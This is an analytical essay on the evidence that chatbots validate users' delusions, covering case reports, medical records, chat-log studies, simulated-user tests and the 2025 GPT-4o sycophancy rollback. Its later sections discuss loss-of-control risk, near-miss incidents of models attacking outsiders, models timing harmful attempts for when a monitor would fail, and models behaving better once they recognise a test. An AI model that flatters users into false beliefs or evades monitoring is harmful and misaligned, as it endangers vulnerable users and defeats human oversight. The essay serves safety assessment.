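In September 2026, Morrin and colleagues at King's College London published 185 accounts collected through a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners and friends wrote the other 90. The clinicians who read the accounts judged that 102 (55.1%) described delusions. In 50 of those (49%), the chatbot reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four accounts described a suicide.

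Two clinicians rated each account, and a third settled disagreements. The two clinicians' agreement (kappa) was 0.52 on whether the person had delusions and only 0.35 on whether this was the person's first mental illness. An assessor needs to know whether the person was already ill, and these accounts are a poor guide to that. Of the users, 54.7% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 8.9% of the relatives and friends, whose form had no question about one. That form did have a question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme.

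Everyone who filled in the form already blamed a chatbot. The collection includes neither chatbot users who came to no harm nor people who became delusional without a chatbot. Only eight accounts mention a recovery, so it also has very little evidence on dechallenge. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their findings preliminary signal detection and make no claim about causation.

Medical records at least establish that the patients were ill. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made it worse. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and to have set off new symptoms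 in only three healthy people.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless, such as looking up recipes. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but doctors ask more questions at a first episode, so they may also be more likely to hear about the chatbot. The researchers chose the 28 because their notes described chatbot use worsening psychosis, so the study can't test whether it does. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but this doesn't mean much, because those months make up more than half of the search period and far more people were using chatbots by then.

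A similar search in Denmark covered about 54,000 psychiatric patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of them, most often delusions (11 patients). The search also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their illness. Staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so these figures don't show how common harm or benefit is.

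The OECD's incident monitor then recorded the Danish study as an incident. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), says that chatbot use had "directly led" to worse mental health, but the researchers had written that the notes were not evidence of a causal effect. An analyst who counted both the study and the entry would count the same 38 patients twice, with a stronger causal claim the second time.

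### The GPT-4o update as an accidental dechallenge

OpenAI began releasing an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff changed its system prompt on the night of 27 April. The next day they started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

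This looks like a dechallenge on hundreds of millions of people at once. If the update caused delusions, new cases should have jumped in late April and then fallen. In Morrin and colleagues' reports, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, which seems suggestive.

However, only 86 of the 185 reports gave a month of onset, and the update was live for about four days. Even if all 86 cases had begun between April and September, about two would have begun in those four days by chance. Doubling the risk would have added about two more, which nobody could identify from dates that give only the month.

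The later cases also fit the theory poorly, because July came two months after the rollback. The version that OpenAI restored may have been harmful too, or the cause may have been ChatGPT's ability to remember earlier conversations, which OpenAI expanded the same month and didn't withdraw. The pattern may instead come from the form, which collected reports from August 2025 to February 2026. People tend to report recent troubles, and someone who fell ill in January 2026 might not have reported it by the time collection ended. Together, these effects could produce a peak in mid-2025 even if the risk never changed.

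OpenAI could have got much better evidence from the A/B test it ran before the launch, in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one. It compared their ratings and usage, and the users seemed to like the update. It could also have compared how often the two groups' conversations showed signs of delusion. By OpenAI's later estimate, which Bergson and colleagues quote, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, about 34,000 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling within a week, and about 400,000 would be enough to detect a 25% rise. Both are small fractions of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. Signs in a conversation aren't a diagnosis, but this randomised comparison would have measured possible harm as well as whether users liked the update.

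### Whether chatbots encourage delusions

Chat logs leave little doubt that chatbots sometimes endorse users' delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyzed such logs and found that 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3% of the users' messages.

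Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, turned logs from 18 of these users into a test. They extracted 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long. After each user message, they had one model write the next reply and another judge it. This resembles replaying a single incident, except that the models are new and the user's words stay fixed. The table gives the share of replies that showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing the user's belief.

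| Replies from | Share with delusion-related behaviour |
|---|---|
| The original chatbot, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The top two rows differ because the researchers chose excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. When GPT-4o received the same messages again, it behaved badly much less often. The fair measure of progress at OpenAI is therefore the drop from 50% to 16%, not from 86%. Excerpts in a newspaper can mislead readers in the same way. The judge was also an OpenAI model, and it matched human raters only 78% of the time (kappa 0.57), so small differences between models mean little.

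Delusion-related behaviour increased in longer conversations. For GPT-5.4, every 100 additional messages of conversation history raised it by about four percentage points, even after controlling for the chatbot's earlier behaviour. Most safety tests use short conversations and would miss this effect.

Simulated users let researchers vary the person as well as the chatbot. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining a vulnerability such as psychosis with an aim such as having a belief confirmed. Each talked to each of nine chatbots three times, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The chatbots behaved most worryingly with users who had psychosis or mania, and much less so with healthy users. Newer versions were usually safer, though Grok was an exception.

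The researchers also replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a calmer one. This made the chatbot's later replies less worrying, and the difference was still there after five turns. So a chatbot's own earlier replies can push it further in the same direction.

These tests can't measure how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure. The scoring is also rough. The software's ratings correlated 0.49 with clinicians' ratings, though the clinicians' ratings correlated only 0.41 with each other. Microsoft AI paid for the clinicians' ratings and employs one of the lead authors, and its chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine tested.

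Other simulations have found similar behaviour. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models over 30 simulated days of emerging psychosis and found four distinct patterns, each harmful in a different way. But simulated users cannot get ill. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which also used them, rightly cautions that its scores measure delusion-related language, not belief.

### Whether encouragement changes what people believe

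Randomised experiments on people have tested this for ordinary beliefs. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, which studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. After eight turns, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In another experiment, it made no difference whether participants thought the advice came from a human or an AI.

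*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly found that a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. These are causal results, because the researchers controlled which replies people saw. But feeling surer about a quarrel is very different from having a delusion, and the quarrel experiment measured the effect of a single conversation.

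*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how small effects might build up. A simplified, invented example gives the idea. A man thinks there is a 10% chance that his employer is spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He asks a chatbot, which replies with a true fact that fits his suspicion. He assumes that such a fact is twice as likely to turn up if he is right, so he doubles the odds. After five replies like this, the odds are

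(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9,

or a probability of 78%. But if the chatbot would have found a supporting fact either way, its replies were no evidence at all, and he should still be at 10%. In the paper's own model, restricting a sycophantic chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The mathematics shows that a spiral is possible under certain assumptions, not that it happens often.

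*The Dynamics of Delusion* looked for spirals in real chat logs. Its statistical model predicted each side's delusional statements from the other side's earlier ones, and it fitted the data much better when it allowed the chatbot to influence the user. Amplification would produce this result, but it could also appear if both sides were responding to the same topic, since nobody assigned the chatbot's replies at random.

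The longest experiment on chatbot use provides little evidence about delusions, because it had no group without a chatbot and delusions were not among its main outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describe the trial, which measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. The assigned conditions made little difference to these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

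Heavy use also makes it harder to tell whether chatbots contribute to delusions. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25. Of the chatbot users whose answers suggested a raised risk of psychosis, 22.0% used one several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the other users. As in a single case, the symptoms may have led to the heavy use, so finding more delusions among heavy users would be weak evidence of harm.

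### What each kind of evidence adds

| Evidence | Can chatbots encourage delusions? | How often do they? | Does it affect people? | Has the harm happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 reports | Reporters describe it, but nobody checked logs | Unknown, since the number of users is missing | Reporters believe so | Alleged, with unverified diagnoses |
| Medical records | Some notes describe it | Unknown, since doctors rarely ask | Some doctors thought so | Patients had psychosis, but the cause is unproven |
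| Real chat logs | Yes | Often, among users chosen because they reported harm | The order of messages fits | The encouragement happened |
| DelusionEval and simulated users | Yes, in many models | Only under test conditions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Randomised experiments | They show flattery, not delusions | Not tested | Yes, for ordinary beliefs | Not tested |

All the sources that examine chatbots' behaviour agree that some chatbots encourage delusions. Several also agree that long conversations are riskier and that OpenAI's newer models do better. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, because some of the people who supplied logs for DelusionEval came through the Human Line Project, which also collected the 185 reports, and because most of the logs and most of the reports involve ChatGPT.

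The sources disagree on whether chatbots cause mental illness in healthy people. Morrin and colleagues' raters suspected a first mental illness in 44.9% of reports, while Bergson and colleagues found that a chatbot seemed to have started the symptoms in only three of 28 patients. Bergson and colleagues' patient records deserve more weight on this question, because doctors had examined the patients and the raters of the reports could barely agree with one another.

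Tests also give different results for the same model. On a scale where 1 means no concern, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 with Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users and 1.9 when an OpenAI model acted as both user and judge. Moore and colleagues found substantial rates of worrying behaviour in every model family, including Claude. They tested different versions, but models may also handle a ten-turn simulation more easily than an excerpt from a long real conversation.

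### Grading the causal claim

It is best to grade two claims separately. It is "probable" that chatbots worsen existing or emerging delusions in some users, but only "possible" that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

The first grade is based on a nearly certain behaviour link, experiments in which agreement made people surer of themselves, and cases in which doctors thought a chatbot had made their patients worse. The claim is also modest, because with hundreds of millions of users it would be true even if the harm were very rare. The grade therefore does not indicate how many people are affected.

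A more cautious assessor would call both claims "possible". *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the proposed mechanisms, points out that no reported case has established causation. It leaves open whether AI triggers delusions, amplifies them or only supplies their content, as radio and television once did. The disagreement is about how far experiments on ordinary beliefs apply to delusions. People with delusions are unusually hard to talk out of them, and a chatbot's agreement may not affect their beliefs much either. I think this is less likely than not, but no experiment has ruled it out.

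The best evidence would come from a trial designed to help patients. Doctors could randomly assign people recovering from psychosis either to their usual chatbot or to one that gently questions delusional ideas. If 30% of patients normally relapsed within a year and the safer chatbot cut this to 20%, a trial with about 300 people in each group would probably detect the difference. That result would move the first claim close to "certain". Dated logs could also raise the grade if they showed people without earlier symptoms becoming delusional only after a chatbot had repeatedly agreed with a passing idea.

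The grade should fall if logs usually showed fully formed delusions before the chatbot said anything to encourage them. It should also fall if a developer made its model much less agreeable for a random half of users and found no difference in psychiatric crises, provided the groups were large enough to reveal one.

### Tests built from known incidents

Some simulations are built from the same cases they seem to confirm. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 reported cases of severe harm, three of them involving psychosis. OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised each case as what the AI did and the harm that followed, then wrote 2,160 new scenarios with the same pattern but people of different ages, sexes and incomes. Four models took part in the resulting conversations, and a smaller version of GPT-5 judged that 37%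 of their classified replies made the situation worse.

These 2,160 scenarios do not add to the evidence of harm from the 18 cases. If the news stories were wrong and the chatbots had played no part in what happened, GPT-5 would still have written the same scenarios, because it worked from the published accounts. The simulated users would also have deteriorated in the same way, because their messages followed a script based on the clinical stages of each illness. The results would be the same whether or not the original claims were true, which in Lane and colleagues' terms is a likelihood ratio of 1.

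The simulation still provides evidence about the behaviour link. It shows that several models often reply to a person in distress in ways that another model rates as harmful. This makes published accounts of chatbots' behaviour more believable and gives developers something to fix. To learn whether such replies hurt people, researchers need evidence from people whose condition could have turned out differently.

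### Harms with no recorded case

Some harms have no case reports. In a catastrophic loss of control, AI systems would act against people's wishes on a huge scale and nobody would be able to stop them. The fact that this has never happened may be less reassuring than it seems.

When no incidents have been recorded, the rule of three used in drug trials can give an upper limit on how often they happen. For example, a translation service might handle 30 million documents with an automatic check that would catch any leak of one customer's text to another. If the check found no leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate would be about one in ten million, which is reassuring for most purposes.

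Suppose AI agents had carried out 300 million tasks without a catastrophe. The true rate could still be as high as one in 100 million tasks. At that rate, ten billion tasks the following year would lead to about 100 catastrophes. Similarly, three years without a catastrophe are compatible with an average of one a year. These upper limits are far too high to be useful when a single event would be unacceptable.

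Even this loose limit holds only if future use resembles past use. Next year's models will be more capable than this year's and will probably have wider permissions, so past use may include almost no relevant exposure. The limit also depends on someone noticing and reporting the event, which might not happen if a system hid its actions or a catastrophe left no survivors to report it.

The incident record includes near misses, such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project during a test and the break-ins that Anthropic found in its own transcripts. They show that models sometimes act against outsiders without anyone wanting them to. To cause a catastrophe, a model would have to attempt something far more harmful, have the access to do it, get past the safeguards and then resist correction.

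Most of the evidence has to come from experiments, because they can examine each of these steps before the steps ever occur together. But multiplying the results can underestimate the risk, because it assumes the steps are unrelated. If a model attempts harm in 1% of tests and a monitor misses 1% of attempts, multiplying gives a one in 10,000 chance of an undetected attempt. If the model made its attempts only when it predicted that the monitor would fail, nearly all of them could go undetected, and the chance would be close to 1%.

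### Acting on tests alone

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues criticize AI safety for being mostly reactive. Character.AI added suicide-prevention features after a lawsuit, for example, and OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic after reports of psychosis. Waiting for cases is bad when each one is a person in hospital, and indefensible when the risk is a catastrophe, because we might not recover from the first one. Drug regulators don't wait for human cases. If a new compound destroys the livers of laboratory animals, they can stop the company from giving it to people.

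The main objection is that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Tests can be too reassuring. OpenAI's formal evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

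Medicine has a similar problem with role-play. Trainee therapists often practise on actors playing patients, but Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that no study has shown that these exercises can predict harm to real patients. They think simulated patients with changing internal states can predict it better. In 369 simulated sessions, they found AI therapists validating delusions, but it is still unknown whether such sessions predict harm any better than role-play with actors.

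Tests can also overstate a risk, especially when the simulated user is trying to provoke a failure. Grok 4 had the worst scores in Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, yet only 5 of the 185 reports involved Grok, compared with about 28 expected from its app share of roughly 15%. This doesn't show that the test was wrong, because the relatives' form had no tick-box for Grok and people may use Grok for different things. But someone should do this check properly. If tests for delusions reliably picked out the models that later drew the most reports per user, there would be more reason to trust similar tests for harms with no reported cases.

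Success there still wouldn't show that the approach works for loss of control. A chatbot that flatters people has no reason to hide it, but a model trying to escape control would have a strong reason to pass the test. A bad result therefore tells the developer much more than a good one. If a model attacks outsiders in a realistic test, the developer knows that it can and sometimes will, but if it doesn't, the developer learns only that it didn't on that occasion.

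### Matching the response to the evidence

The table below is an illustration of how a regulator or developer might respond.

| State of the evidence | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism, with no tests or cases | A new memory feature might entrench false beliefs | Test it before release and keep the logs |
| Tests show the behaviour, and any harm would be limited and reversible | A chatbot praises simulated users' reckless spending | Fix it, then release it to a small random group and measure the harm |
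| Tests show the behaviour, and the harm could be catastrophic | An agent copies itself to outside computers whenever it can | Withhold the model, or remove the access it would need, until outside testers are satisfied with the safeguards |
| Causation is "possible" | Psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well | Preserve logs, question reporters, ask doctors to record chatbot use, and start a study |
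| Causation is "probable" | Worsening of existing delusions | Make the model less agreeable, warn doctors and users, and compare crises before and after |
| Causation is established and the harm outweighs the benefit | None yet for delusions | Withdraw the version or restrict who can use it |

The catastrophic example gets a stronger response than the "probable" one, even though nobody has been hurt, because a mistake there couldn't be undone. It also matters how difficult or harmful the response itself would be. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, without a confirmed case of harm, which was easy because it had an earlier version ready. Taking chatbots away from psychiatric patients altogether would be harder to justify, since almost as many of the Danish patients seemed to use them constructively as seemed to come to harm.
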